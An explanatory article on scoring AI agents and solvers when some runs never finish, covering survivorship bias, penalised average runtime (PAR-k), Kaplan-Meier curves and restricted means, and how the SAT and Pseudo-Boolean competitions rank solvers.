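# Reporting agent speed and quality when some tasks are never completed

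## Why averages over finished runs mislead

Evaluations of AI agents, robots and problem-solving programs usually give each system the same tasks and report how many it completed and how fast, cheaply or well it worked. Every task counts toward the completion rate, but a system that gives up or runs out of time on a task has no completion time for it, so evaluators have to decide how to handle the missing value. They often leave it out and average over the finished runs, which can rank a weaker system above a stronger one. Medical statisticians have long had the same problem with patients who die or leave a study before anyone can measure the outcome, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

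### Two agents and ten tasks

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, five easy and five hard, with a limit of 60 minutes on each. Agent A finishes the easy tasks in 10 minutes each and four of the hard ones in 40 minutes each, but runs out of time on the fifth. Agent B finishes the easy tasks in 12 minutes each and none of the hard ones. B isn't faster than A on any task. Yet B's completed runs average 12 minutes, while A's average (5 × 10 + 4 × 40) / 9 = 23.3 minutes. Someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that B is nearly twice as fast.

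The figures of 12 and 23.3 are *success-only averages*, which are means over completed runs only. A's average is higher because it includes four hard tasks that B's does not. If B had completed one hard task in 50 minutes, its average would have risen from 12 to 18.3, making B look slower even though it had completed more tasks. A could lower its average to 10 by refusing every hard task.

Other rules fill in the missing values or limit the comparison to cases with none missing. All figures below are in minutes and come from the same twenty runs.

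| Rule | What happens to a timeout | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only average | Left out | 23.3 | 12 |
| Commonly solved tasks | Left out, with every task that either agent missed | 10 | 12 |
| Timeouts counted at the limit | Counts as 60 | 27 | 36 |
| PAR-2 | Counts as 120 | 33 | 66 |
| PAR-10 | Counts as 600 | 81 | 306 |
| Time per success | Adds 60 to the total time, nothing to the number of successes | 30 | 72 |

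B ranks first under the success-only average and second under every other rule. This is a *rank reversal*, meaning that a different system leads when the analyst summarises the same runs by another rule.

The rules also measure different things, so agreement between them is partly luck. *Commonly solved tasks* are those that every compared system completed. Here they are the five easy ones, and the result (10 against 12) is the fairest available comparison of pace on work that both agents can do. However, it leaves out A's four extra successes. Adding more agents can also shrink the set of tasks. If a third agent solved only one task, the comparison would be reduced to that task.

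Counting each timeout as 60 minutes gives the exact average wait for a user who abandons any task still unfinished after an hour, which is 27 minutes with A and 36 with B. But it underestimates how long the tasks would take to complete, because the unfinished ones would have taken more than 60 minutes. Tornede, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021) point out in *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* that, for programs that pick the best solver for each problem, recording the limit as the runtime and ignoring the stopped runs both underestimate the true runtime.

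*PAR-k*, short for penalised average runtime, is a mean over all runs in which each unsolved one counts as k times the limit. With n runs, a limit C, and u unsolved runs,

PAR-k = (sum of the completed runs' times + k × C × u) / n.

The penalty is a measure, in minutes, of how bad a failure is. PAR-2 suits someone who considers an unsolved task as bad as losing two hours, and PAR-10 suits someone who considers it as bad as losing ten. At k = 10, penalties account for 300 of B's 306 minutes and 60 of A's 81, so the ranking is close to a ranking by completion rate, with speed only breaking ties. Users of solvers have had to work out how to choose a sensible k, and they should be the ones to decide.

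*Time per success*, or *cost per success* where the unit is money, divides everything spent, failures included, by the number of completed runs. A spent 270 minutes for nine successes and B 360 for five. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a platform for benchmarking numerical optimisation programs, derive the same figure from a thought experiment. Imagine a program that starts afresh after every failure until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected total time is

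E(time) = E(time of a success) + ((1 − p) / p) × E(time of a failure).

For A this is 23.3 + (0.1 / 0.9) × 60 = 30, and for B it is 12 + 1 × 60 = 72. *A practical guide to implementing zero-order-hold interplanetary trajectory legs* (2026), a paper on planning spacecraft routes, also applies the measure to sets of 128 optimisation runs, and includes all the computational effort spent on unsuccessful runs in the numerator.

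The thought experiment mainly depends on the runs being repetitions of what is in effect one problem, with a similar distribution of times. Hansen and colleagues make this assumption, so they do not average across different functions. The two agents' runs don't meet this condition because the ten tasks differ in difficulty, and B might restart on a hard task forever. The 72 minutes is therefore the time B spent per success on this particular mix of tasks, and should not be taken as the expected wait on the next one. With no successes, the figure is undefined.

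The figure also depends heavily on when a system gives up. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it can be a fault or a virtue depending on whether one regards the stopping rule as part of the program. Suppose B learned to abandon each hard task after 15 minutes. Its total would fall to 60 + 75 = 135 minutes and its time per success to 27 minutes, putting it ahead of A. That saving would benefit a buyer with an endless supply of easy tasks, but not one who needs the hard tasks done.

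Some benchmarks report an efficiency ratio, reference time divided by actual time, instead of a time. A *zero-credit efficiency score* averages this ratio over all tasks and counts each unfinished task as zero. If a reference worker needs 10 minutes for an easy task and 40 for a hard one, A scores 1 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth, an average of 0.90. B scores 10/12 on the easy tasks and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.42. Counting a failure as zero amounts to treating it as infinitely slow, because the ratio approaches zero as the actual time grows. But an infinite time would make an average of times infinite, while a zero removes only that task's contribution to the average ratio.

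The success-only average is still useful. It is the right number for the question "how long will this take if it works?", which matters to someone who has just started an agent, wants to know when to come back, and will know at once whether the result is any good. It also needs no penalty for failures, so there is no need to argue about how much a failure should count. Reporting it beside the completion rate does little harm if readers know that the averages cover different tasks. A reader who sees "12 minutes, five of ten" and "23.3 minutes, nine of ten" will then suspect that the second average includes harder tasks.

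Even together, the completion rate and the success-only average don't show which agent is faster on the tasks both can do. If A takes 20 minutes on each easy task and 27.5 on each of the four hard tasks it completes, its completion rate and success-only average are still 90% and 23.3 minutes, but B is now faster on every task that both can do. To distinguish this case from the previous one, the reader needs times for the separate tasks, or at least an average over the tasks both agents completed.

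### Selection by success

This error is called *survivorship bias*. It arises when an analyst studies only the cases that passed some selection, and the selection is related to what is being studied. Here the selection is success, which depends on both the task and the system. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so the completed runs come from an easier set of tasks than the full list, which makes every system's average time too low. A and B also fail on different tasks, so their averages cover different mixes of easy and hard tasks. Four of A's nine completed runs are on hard tasks, but none of B's five are. If A and B had failed on the same tasks, both averages would still be too low, but the comparison between them would be fair.

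Trial statisticians call the corresponding problem *truncation by death*. If a trial compares two treatments by patients' quality of life after a year, that outcome is undefined for patients who have died. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* diagrams the problem with four variables: the treatment, survival, the outcome, and a common cause, such as age, that affects both survival and the outcome. The diagram also fits a benchmark, with the agent in place of the treatment, completion in place of survival, time taken in place of quality of life, and task difficulty in place of age. Random assignment does not solve the problem. As *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains, it makes the groups comparable at the start, but if the treatment affects who survives, the survivors of the two groups are no longer comparable.

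Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025) review the remedies in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* and stress that each targets a different effect. One remedy gives patients who die a poor score, similar to PAR-k. Another uses the measurements up to death, much as a benchmark might record time until a run stopped. A third estimates the effect among the "always survivors", the patients who would have survived under either treatment, who correspond to the commonly solved tasks. The observed survivors in one arm are a different group because they also include patients who would have died under the other treatment, just as A's completed runs include four tasks that B could not complete. Nobody can observe which patients are always survivors, since each receives only one treatment, but a benchmark can identify the commonly solved tasks by running both agents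 on every task.

The choice matters little in Pham and colleagues' own example, a trial of 686 cancer patients that compared a single dose of radiotherapy with several. By the eighth week, 38% of one group and 40% of the other had died and so had no health score. The difference in score between the groups ranged from −2.75 to −4.04 on a scale of 100, depending on the rule and the method of estimation, and no version gave evidence of a real difference. Pham and colleagues regard a plain comparison of survivors as defensible there on the assumption that the choice of radiotherapy did not affect who died, and the similar death rates support that assumption. A left 10% of its tasks unfinished and B left 50%, so a comparison of their finished runs lacks that support.

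Real benchmarks often look more like the two agents. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compares methods for predicting the time to an event in 1,470 planned experiments, some of which never finished. The failures depended on the method. Some methods ran out of time, some ran out of memory, and others hit numerical errors on awkward data. The main analysis uses the successful runs, so the paper repeats it on the datasets that every method completed, to check for survivorship bias. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026), which tests language-model agents on long searches, handles unfinished runs before the analysis. An agent that reaches its limit without an answer resumes from where it stopped, up to five times. The paper's reason is that discarding these runs would skew the accuracy figures towards the easier parts of each benchmark.

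### How a run can end

Every failure discussed so far has been a timeout, but runs can end in three ways, and the statistics below depend on distinguishing them. A *completed run* reaches a correct result within its limit. A *timeout* is a run stopped at a limit on time, steps or money before it produces a result. A *terminal failure* ends on its own when the agent submits a wrong answer, gives up, or gets into a state from which it cannot succeed. More time might have turned a timeout into a success, but it would not have helped a terminal failure.

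The proportions differ widely between benchmarks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), where agents work at a command line for up to 90 minutes, 518 of the 660 unresolved runs (79%) were timeouts, 19% were early exits by the agent, and the rest were faults in the test equipment. Few of the timeouts were near misses, as the stopped runs had earned on average between 0.10 and 0.35 of the available reward, depending on the model. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, repeats runs that fail because of equipment faults, which are not evidence about the agent, and keeps the agent's own failures in the results.

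An agent can complete a task and still time out. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) sorts runs on Terminal-Bench, another set of command-line tasks, into passes, wrong answers and timeouts. The graders also check the state a timed-out agent leaves behind, and 11.8% of the timeouts they graded passed. In those runs, the agent had reached a correct result but kept working. The runs count as completed by the definitions above, but we know only that their completion times were no longer than the limit.

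Systems also differ in how they fail. *ClawBench* (2026) gave agents 153 everyday online tasks, with a 30-minute limit for each. GPT-5.4's failures were mostly quick. Its failed runs typically lasted 188 seconds and its passing runs 437 seconds, and only 3.9% of its runs hit the limit. GLM-5 timed out in 48.4% of its runs, and its failed runs typically lasted the full 30 minutes. The median over all runs was 196 seconds for GPT-5.4, less than half its typical passing time. For GLM-5, the median over all runs was 1,734 seconds, compared with 1,089 seconds for its passing runs.

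Another simple rule is to record how long each run lasted, however it ended, and average all the runs. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents on biological data, records steps, time and cost up to the point of a timeout or crash. Aggarwal and colleagues stop the clock when the agent ends its run or reaches the limit, and report the mean time over all tasks next to the mean score. This average accurately measures how long the agent occupies the machine, but it is a misleading measure of speed because it also depends on how the agent fails. Giving up early lowers the average, and continuing without progress raises it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds a task at its low reasoning setting, because it kept repeating actions that did not work, and 268 seconds at medium, while its score rose from 33.6% at low to 57.6% at medium. The average time therefore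 needs to be read alongside the score.

### Runs stopped early

A timeout contains some information. We know that a run stopped at 60 minutes needed more than 60 minutes to finish, but not how much more. Statisticians call such a value *right-censored*. According to *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, this happens in medicine when the study ends before the patient relapses or dies, when researchers lose contact with the patient, or when some other event makes further observation impossible. Writers on agents have begun to adopt the idea. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) defines T as the number of interactions an agent needs to complete a task and C as the number its budget allows, so the observer sees only the smaller of the two, min(T, C).

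Censoring is easy to handle when all runs have the same limit. It gets harder when runs are cut off at different times, because of a power cut or a budget that differed from run to run. Suppose three of five runs complete their tasks, at 10, 20 and 40 minutes, and the other two are stopped at 15 and 60 minutes. The share of runs that would still be unfinished at minute 30 is uncertain, because the run stopped at 15 might or might not have finished by then. Leaving that run out discards the fact that it lasted 15 minutes, but counting it as permanently unfinished is too harsh.

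The *Kaplan-Meier curve*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each stopped run up to the moment it stopped. At every completion time the analyst counts the runs still under observation just before it, works out what fraction of those did not finish at that moment, and multiplies the fractions together. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, give the formula for programs that solve logical formulas:

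S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all completion times tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of runs that finished at tᵢ and nᵢ the number still going just before it. For the five runs the calculation is short.

| Minute | What happens | Runs going just before | Fraction that goes on | Share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One run completes | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 15 | One run stops early | 4 | no change | 0.8 |
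| 20 | One run completes | 3 | 2/3 | 0.533 |
| 40 | One run completes | 2 | 1/2 | 0.267 |
| 60 | The last run stops | 1 | no change | 0.267 |

The stop at 15 minutes does not move the curve, but it makes the next step larger, because the next completion is one out of three runs instead of one out of four. At minute 30 the estimated share of runs unfinished is 0.533.

A curve is awkward to rank by, and the ordinary mean is out of reach, since nobody knows how long the last run would have gone on. The usual substitute is the *restricted mean time*, the average time spent up to a stated limit. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, who recommend it for clinical trials, define it as the mean of min(T, t*), where t* is the limit, and this equals the area under the curve from zero to t*. Up to 60 minutes the area consists of four rectangles:

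10 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.533 + 20 × 0.267 = 34.0 minutes.

The average over only the successful runs among the same five is (10 + 20 + 40) / 3 = 23.3 minutes. Treating the stopping times as completion times gives (10 + 20 + 40 + 15 + 60) / 5 = 29 minutes. Both underestimate the time spent within the hour, because the first leaves out the longest run and the second counts the fourth run as finished at 15 minutes.

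The figure of 34 minutes can also be calculated without the curve. Three runs lasted longer than the one stopped at 15 minutes. Counting only time within the hour, they took 20, 40 and 60 minutes, an average of 40. The Kaplan-Meier method in effect counts the stopped run as 40 minutes too, and (10 + 20 + 40 + 60 + 40) / 5 is 34. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same two tools to language-model agents. It plots Kaplan-Meier curves of how many steps pass before agents make a claim that ends the episode, and reports the restricted mean up to 20 steps.

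When all runs have the same time limit, none of these methods is necessary. Every run either finishes or reaches the limit, so each value of min(T, t*) is known, and the restricted mean is the ordinary average of these values, as Royston and Parmar note. This is the same as the rule "timeouts counted at the limit" in the table of the two agents. Agent A's curve drops to 0.5 at 10 minutes and to 0.1 at 40, so the area beneath it is 10 × 1 + 30 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 27. Agent B's curve drops to 0.5 at 12 minutes and stays there, so its area is 12 + 48 × 0.5 = 36. A benchmark that counts timeouts as 60 minutes is therefore already reporting a restricted mean. It should report the limit with the mean, because raising the limit to 90 minutes might change the result.

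Terminal failures must count as runs that never finish, not as stopped runs. If the fourth run had handed in a wrong answer at 15 minutes, it would never complete the task, so it should not be given the average time of runs that were still making progress. In the restricted mean it would count as the full 60 minutes, so the total would become 10 + 20 + 40 + 60 + 60 and the average would rise from 34 to 38. PhAIL, a robot benchmark, applies this rule by recording terminal failures as infinite times.

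Crediting a stopped run with the average of the runs that continued past that point assumes that whether a run stops is unrelated to how long it would have taken. Clark and colleagues call such censoring "noninformative", meaning that those who drop out at a given time should be as likely to have the event later as those who remain. The assumption fails, in their example, when a patient leaves a trial because the drug is toxic or the disease is getting worse. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, which deals with COVID-19 data, adds that the comparison is between people alike in exposure and other recorded characteristics, which for tasks would include difficulty.

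Krüger and colleagues met the condition by design. Some of their formulas kept a solver busy for more than ten days, so they had to cut runs off. They set each run's cut-off at 5,000 seconds plus a random period that averaged 12 hours, so it did not depend on how the run was going. A single fixed limit is equally safe up to that limit, because it stops all unfinished runs after the same amount of time, whatever their progress. It is not safe to have an operator stop the runs that seem stuck. A budget in money is also unsafe if the analyst wants to measure time, because an agent that is struggling may spend faster and so reach its budget after fewer minutes.

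An analyst cannot tell from the stopping record alone whether the assumption holds, but can calculate how much the result depends on it. If the run stopped at 15 minutes was about to succeed, the restricted mean of the five runs is just over 29 minutes. If it would never have succeeded, the mean is 38. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 34 lies between them, and an analyst who does not know why the run stopped can report the whole range.

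## The SAT Competition: counting each timeout double

A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every formula, and some formulas would take even the best solvers far longer than any contest could allow.

The SAT Competition, which began in its present form in 2002, runs these programs on a common set of formulas, or *instances*. A solver that beats the others on most instances may still time out on some that they solve, so the organisers have to decide how to score a timeout, and they have changed the rule several times.

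### The purse and the vote of 2009

In 2005 and 2007 the organisers used a "purse" system designed by Allen Van Gelder. Roughly, the solvers that solved an instance split its points, with further points for speed and for success on families of related instances. An instance that only one solver could solve was therefore worth much more to that solver than an easy one. *The SAT 2009 competition results* (Le Berre, Roussel and colleagues, 2009) credits the system with accounting for power, robustness and speed, and with drawing attention to unusual solvers. It also lists complaints that the scores were hard to check, perhaps gave too much weight to being unusual, and depended on which other solvers had entered.

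The purse score gave considerable weight to being unusual. SAT Competition (2009) published scores under several rules for one set of 201 instances from 2007. On that set, the solver TTS had the highest purse score, 36,457, after solving 37 instances, while minisat solved 71 and scored 24,601. Someone looking for new ideas might well prefer TTS, but minisat would usually be the better choice for solving a formula.

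A different fault is that a program's score depends on its rivals. Consider a simplified purse in which each instance carries 1,000 points, shared equally among the programs that solve it. If A alone solves two instances and B alone solves a third, A leads by 2,000 to 1,000. If two more programs then enter and both solve A's instances but not B's, A drops to 667 points and B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Some contests accept this. In the MiniZinc Challenge, for constraint solvers, certain entries cannot win prizes but still alter the scores of the others (MiniZinc, 2026).

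For 2009 the organisers wanted a score that depended only on the instances, the limits and the hardware, so that anybody could later run a new solver and compare it with the entrants. They still had to decide how to weigh speed against failures. In their example, solver A solves 100 instances in 1,000 seconds in total, and solver B solves the same 100 in 100 seconds, but A also solves one instance that B cannot. The organisers thought there was probably no single answer to which solver was better, and that it depended on what the user needed.

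One proposal ranked solvers by the number of instances solved and used total time only to break ties. A solver that solves more instances then ranks higher, however slow it is. The argument was that an ordinary user wants the solver most likely to solve the next instance. The ranking was also simple to reproduce, and many papers already sorted their tables that way.

Another proposal added up the running times plus a penalty for each unsolved instance, so enough speed could make up for a failure. A still wins the puzzle under this rule at any realistic limit, because B saves only 900 seconds. A third version added up the logarithms of the times, on the reasoning that people notice the difference between 100 and 1,000 seconds but care much less about the difference between 100 and 200. Each solved instance contributed log₁₀(1 + t), and each unsolved one contributed log₁₀((1 + limit) × penalty).

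Taking logarithms reverses the answer. Suppose A takes 10 seconds on each of the hundred shared instances and B takes 1 second, with a limit of 5,000 seconds and a penalty of 10. Lower scores are better, and on the shared instances A scores 104.1 and B scores 30.1. B's failure adds only 4.7. Being ten times faster on easy instances therefore outweighs the failure many times over, although it saves 15 minutes in total.

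Marijn Heule proposed a further penalty for every family of instances in which a solver solved nothing, to favour solvers that work on many kinds of problem. Le Berre and colleagues report that the entrants cast nine votes for counting solved instances first, four for Heule's scheme and three for summed time with a penalty.

The new rule's tie-break decided the main prize for application instances. The solvers precosat and glucose each solved 204, and precosat won because it took 180,346 seconds against 218,826. The rule had a drawback further down the ranking, where two extra instances outweighed a difference of 84,737 seconds, or more than 23 hours of computing. CircUs finished fourth with 196 solved in 229,285 seconds, and MiniSat 2.1 finished sixth with 194 solved in 144,548 seconds. With that stage's 10,000-second limit, PAR-2 would have added 40,000 seconds to MiniSat's time relative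 to CircUs's for the two instances, and MiniSat would still have placed ahead.

For some years, solvers were still ranked first by the number of instances they solved. *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) used total time to break ties, and the SAT Challenge (2012) counted instances solved within 900 seconds. By 2019 the organisers were using PAR-2, a penalised average that researchers had developed for tuning solvers automatically. PAR-2 was essentially the same as the proposal that had received three votes.

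### What one more solved instance is worth

*SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) gives a time limit of 5,000 seconds. An unsolved instance scores double that, 10,000, and the lowest score wins.

Solving one more instance therefore replaces 10,000 with some time t between 0 and 5,000. This offsets nearly 10,000 seconds of running time on other instances if the solver finishes almost immediately, and about 5,000 if it finishes just before the limit. If the puzzle's solvers were ten times slower, so that A took 10,000 seconds on the shared instances and B took 1,000, A's total would be 10,000 + t and B's would be 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000. B would win if A needed more than 1,000 seconds for its extra instance.

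The score jumps at the time limit. A run that succeeds after 4,999 seconds scores 4,999, while one that would have succeeded two seconds later scores 10,000. A solver gains nothing by giving up early, because an answer of "unknown" after ten seconds scores the same as a timeout, whereas giving up early can improve an agent's time per success, as the example of agent B abandoning its hard tasks showed. The organisers disqualify a solver that gives a wrong answer, since a solver's speed is of little use to someone who cannot trust its answers. In the main track, a solver must also supply a proof when it reports that a formula has no solution, and the organisers treat the instance as unsolved if they cannot check the proof in time.

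With n instances, a limit C and u unsolved instances as before, and T for the total time of a solver's completed runs, the difference between two solvers' scores is

PAR-k(A) − PAR-k(B) = [T(A) − T(B) + k × C × (u(A) − u(B))] / n.

If two solvers have different numbers of failures, the difference in their penalties grows with k while the difference in their total time on solved instances stays fixed. The solver with fewer failures therefore leads once k exceeds the difference in total time divided by the product of the time limit C and the difference in failures. If they have equal numbers of failures, the solver with less total time leads. For large enough k, PAR-k therefore gives the same ranking as counting solved instances and breaking ties by time.

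The published 2007 scores show the same change under the logarithmic rule, where lower scores are again better. On the set where minisat solved 71 instances, a version of SATzilla solved 69, with somewhat shorter times.

| Penalty | minisat, 71 solved | SATzilla, 69 solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,172.96 | 1,168.11 |
| 100 | 1,302.96 | 1,300.11 |
| 1,000 | 1,432.96 | 1,432.11 |
| 10,000 | 1,562.96 | 1,564.11 |

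Each tenfold increase in the penalty adds one point per unsolved instance. SATzilla has two more unsolved instances than minisat, so its lead shrinks by two points in every row, and it falls behind in the last row.

*SAT Race 2019* (Heule, Järvisalo and Suda, 2019) compared PAR-2 with a plain count of solved instances and found that the two rankings had different winners. CaDiCaL solved the most instances, 244 of 400. A solver from the MapleLCM family solved 241 but won under PAR-2, with a lower score of 4,525 against CaDiCaL's 4,583. These scores imply that the winner spent about 53,000 seconds less on the instances it solved, if the 241 belong to the same version of the program as the winning score. Its three extra failures added only 30,000 seconds to its total. With the time limit of 5,000 seconds, the two solvers would tie at k = 53,000 / (3 × 5,000), or about 3.5, so CaDiCaL would have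 won under PAR-4 but not under PAR-3.

Heule and colleagues describe k as a balance between the average runtime of successful runs and the number of solved instances. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*, Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024) justify PAR-2 on the grounds that it favours faster solvers instead of only counting what they solve. That is a reason to prefer a small k to a very large one, but it doesn't explain why k should be 2 rather than 4.

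Even at k = 2, most of the score usually comes from failures. The winner of the 2024 main track, kissat-sc2024, solved 306 of 400 instances and scored 2,788, of which 2,350, or 84%, came from the 94 unsolved instances. This matters when a contest sets targets as percentages of PAR-2. SMT-COMP is a similar contest for solvers whose formulas can also contain arithmetic and other kinds of data. Under the rules of SMT-COMP (2026), a solver derived from somebody else's program can win only if it improves on the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10%. A derived solver could improve that much on kissat-sc2024's score by cutting the running time on the 306 solved instances by almost two thirds, or by solving between 12 and 23 more instances, depending on how long they took.

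### Three columns of one table

Pseudo-Boolean solvers work on a related problem, in which each constraint requires a weighted sum of true-or-false variables to reach a threshold. Their contest used to rank solvers by number solved, with time as the tie-break. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) made PAR-2 its main ranking and kept the old one as secondary. Solvers had an hour per instance, so each failure counted as 7,200 seconds.

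The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) results, presented in July, list each solver's total PAR-2 score and the number of instances it solved. Subtracting 7,200 from the total for each unsolved instance, then dividing by the number solved, gives the success-only average. The figures below cover five of the 45 solvers in the track for optimisation problems with linear constraints, which had 585 instances.

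| PAR-2 rank | Solver | Solved | PAR-2 total (s) | Average per solved instance (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local-PB | 369 | 1,607,474 | 142 |
| 2 | UWrMaxSat-SCIP 2.0.4 | 348 | 1,758,090 | 149 |
| 4 | UWrMaxSat-SCIP 2.0.3 | 334 | 1,855,028 | 143 |
| 6 | Hybrid-CASHWMaxSATDisjComS-AdaptRndingSat v2 | 354 | 1,911,915 | 703 |
| 44 | PRINTEMPS | 10 | 4,140,002 | 0.2 |

The hybrid solver solved six more instances than UWrMaxSat-SCIP 2.0.4 and would have come second in a ranking by instances solved. Under PAR-2, solving those six avoided 43,200 seconds in penalties, but the hybrid spent about 197,000 seconds more on the instances it solved, so it came sixth. PAR-10 would have reversed the order of these two solvers, but PAR-9 would not.

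Averaging time over solved instances alone would have almost reversed the ranking. PRINTEMPS solved ten instances in a total of about two seconds and failed on the other 575, yet by this average it looks several hundred times faster than the winner. The distortion is smaller but perhaps more dangerous for the two versions of UWrMaxSat-SCIP. The newer version solved 14 more instances than the older one, but its average time was 149 seconds rather than 143, so a developer who looked only at the averages might conclude that the update had made the program slower.

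A similar reversal occurred in the track for decision problems. One version of the solver AY solved 289 of 492 instances but ranked 32nd, behind a version that also writes proofs and solved only 273. The first version averaged 868 seconds per solved instance, and the second averaged 165. PAR-4 would have ranked the first version higher.

Among the solvers that run on a single processor core, Local-PB came first in both tracks, by count as well as by PAR-2. Its first place doesn't depend on k, unlike most of the places below it.

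The tables from CRIL, the French laboratory that hosts the contest, list all three measures together for problems in which a solver may break some constraints for a penalty. In one track of 208 instances, UWrMaxSat-SCIP solved 179 at an average of 59.70 seconds, while exact-printemps solved 144 at an average of 14.15 seconds. The column headed PAR2 should be reused with care, because PRINTEMPS solved none of the 208 instances and scored 759,992, or about 3,650 seconds per failure, whereas PAR-2 with a one-hour limit would count each failure as 7,200 seconds.

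### Solved instances against time

The organisers of these contests also publish a plot with one curve per solver, usually called a cactus plot. Each curve goes up one step at each of the solver's completion times, so its height at 100 seconds is the number of instances the solver would have solved with a 100-second limit. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *PB'25 competition* (2025) page explains its plots this way, with the axes swapped.

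Since every run has the same limit, the curve is a Kaplan-Meier curve turned upside down and multiplied by the number of instances. PAR-2 can be read from it as an area. If N(t) is the number of instances solved by time t,

n × PAR-2 = (area between N(t) and the horizontal line at n, from 0 to C) + C × u.

The area is the time the solver spent, with timeouts counted at the limit, and the last term is the extra penalty for failures. Two solvers can have the same total but very different curves. One curve may rise steeply and then flatten, so that solver would gain little from more time, while the other is still rising at the limit. Where two curves cross, the lead in solved instances changes, so the plot shows how much a ranking by count depends on the limit.

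Le Berre and colleagues labelled two of their 2009 plots "timeout matters !", and the results from the two phases of that contest support this. In the first phase on application instances, which had a shorter time limit, MiniSat 2.1 came second with 155 solved and CircUs came eleventh with 144. In the second phase, with a longer limit and both programs unchanged, CircUs solved 196 and MiniSat 194.

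The plot doesn't show which instances each solver solved, because it sorts each solver's times separately. Two solvers with identical curves may have solved quite different formulas, and a solver like TTS would have a low curve even if no other solver could solve its instances. The purse rewarded this kind of difference, but PAR-2 and the plot don't capture it.

### Shorter limits

Users often cannot wait 5,000 seconds. In 2024, engineers at Amazon Web Services, which runs the parallel solvers, told the organisers that the time limits were too long for most of the company's applications. They recommended 1,000 seconds for the parallel track and 200 for the cloud track, where a solver runs on many machines at once, and said the shorter limits would leave the results mostly unchanged.

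The organisers took the advice for the parallel track. They cut its limit from 5,000 seconds in 2024 to 1,000 in 2025, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* pages for those years. A failure there now counts as 2,000 seconds instead of 10,000, and an instance that takes 1,500 seconds is now a failure. In the first contest under the new limit, MallobSat beat the runner-up by only 3% in PAR-2, according to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025). A lead that small may disappear with a different k. The 2019 winner's lead was a little over 1%.

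For 2026 the organisers kept PAR-2 in every track and kept the time limits of 5,000 seconds in the main track and 1,000 in the parallel track. They added separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which compete under the same limits for their own awards (*Competition Tracks*, 2026). The call for entries (SAT Competition, 2026) defines PAR-2 as an average and the rules page describes it as a sum, but both give the same ranking on a fixed set of instances.

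For impatient users, SMT-COMP instead publishes a separate ranking for performance within 24 seconds. In the parallel track of SMT-COMP (2025), three of the seven divisions had a different winner at 24 seconds than at the full time limit. In the division for formulas about fixed-width binary numbers, Bitwuzla won at 24 seconds and STP-Parti-Bitwuzla won at the full limit. Yices2 won the other two divisions at 24 seconds, but at the full limit SMTS won one and Z3-Parti-Z3pp won the other.

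With two rankings, nobody has to decide how many seconds to count for a failure before publishing the results. A user who needs an answer within half a minute can use the short ranking, and one who can leave a solver running can use the long one. The organisers still chose the 24-second limit, though, and a user with five minutes would need the curve.

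## Tuning and choosing solvers: where a penalty should come from

A contest scores finished solvers, but two kinds of program apply a scoring rule while a solver is still being built. A *configurator* tries out settings of a solver on sample problems and keeps whichever scores best. An *algorithm selector* learns from past runs which of several solvers to use on each new problem. Many of these runs hit a time limit, so the score given to a timeout affects what gets built as well as how it ranks.

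Penalised average runtime comes from this work. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2014; first published in 2009) describes a configurator that automates a routine programmers follow by hand. It changes one parameter at a time and keeps each change that improves the score. When no single change helps, it alters several parameters at random and starts improving again from there. Few people could do this thoroughly themselves. CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, for example, had 63 parameters worth tuning and about 10³⁷ combinations of settings.

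Hutter and colleagues needed a single number to summarize all the runs of one setting, and in preliminary experiments they tried both the mean runtime and the median. Tuning for the mean gave settings that performed well overall and also had competitive medians. The median has the advantage that timeouts need no exact value as long as they fall in the slower half, but the settings tuned for it timed out on a large share of the instances, though less than half. For example, a setting that solves 51 of 100 instances in 1 second each and none of the others has a median of 1 second, so it beats a setting that solves all 100 in 2 seconds each.

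The mean, however, requires a value for every timeout, so Hutter and colleagues introduced penalized average runtime (PAR) and counted each unsuccessful run as ten times the limit. The limit was 5 seconds in five of their tuning tasks, so a failure counted as 50 seconds. They explain why failures need a penalty, but not why it should be ten times the limit rather than two or fifty times.

Configurators also stop runs to save time. ParamILS can abandon a setting once its average is certain to exceed twice that of the best setting so far. It ranks abandoned settings by how many instances they had solved. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an agent that tunes solvers for problems with whole-number variables. The agent uses a stricter limit, stopping a trial at twice the time of the default or of the best setting so far, whichever is shorter. It may still read the log of a stopped trial,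 but the recorded time is only a lower bound, so the setting cannot be chosen as the best.

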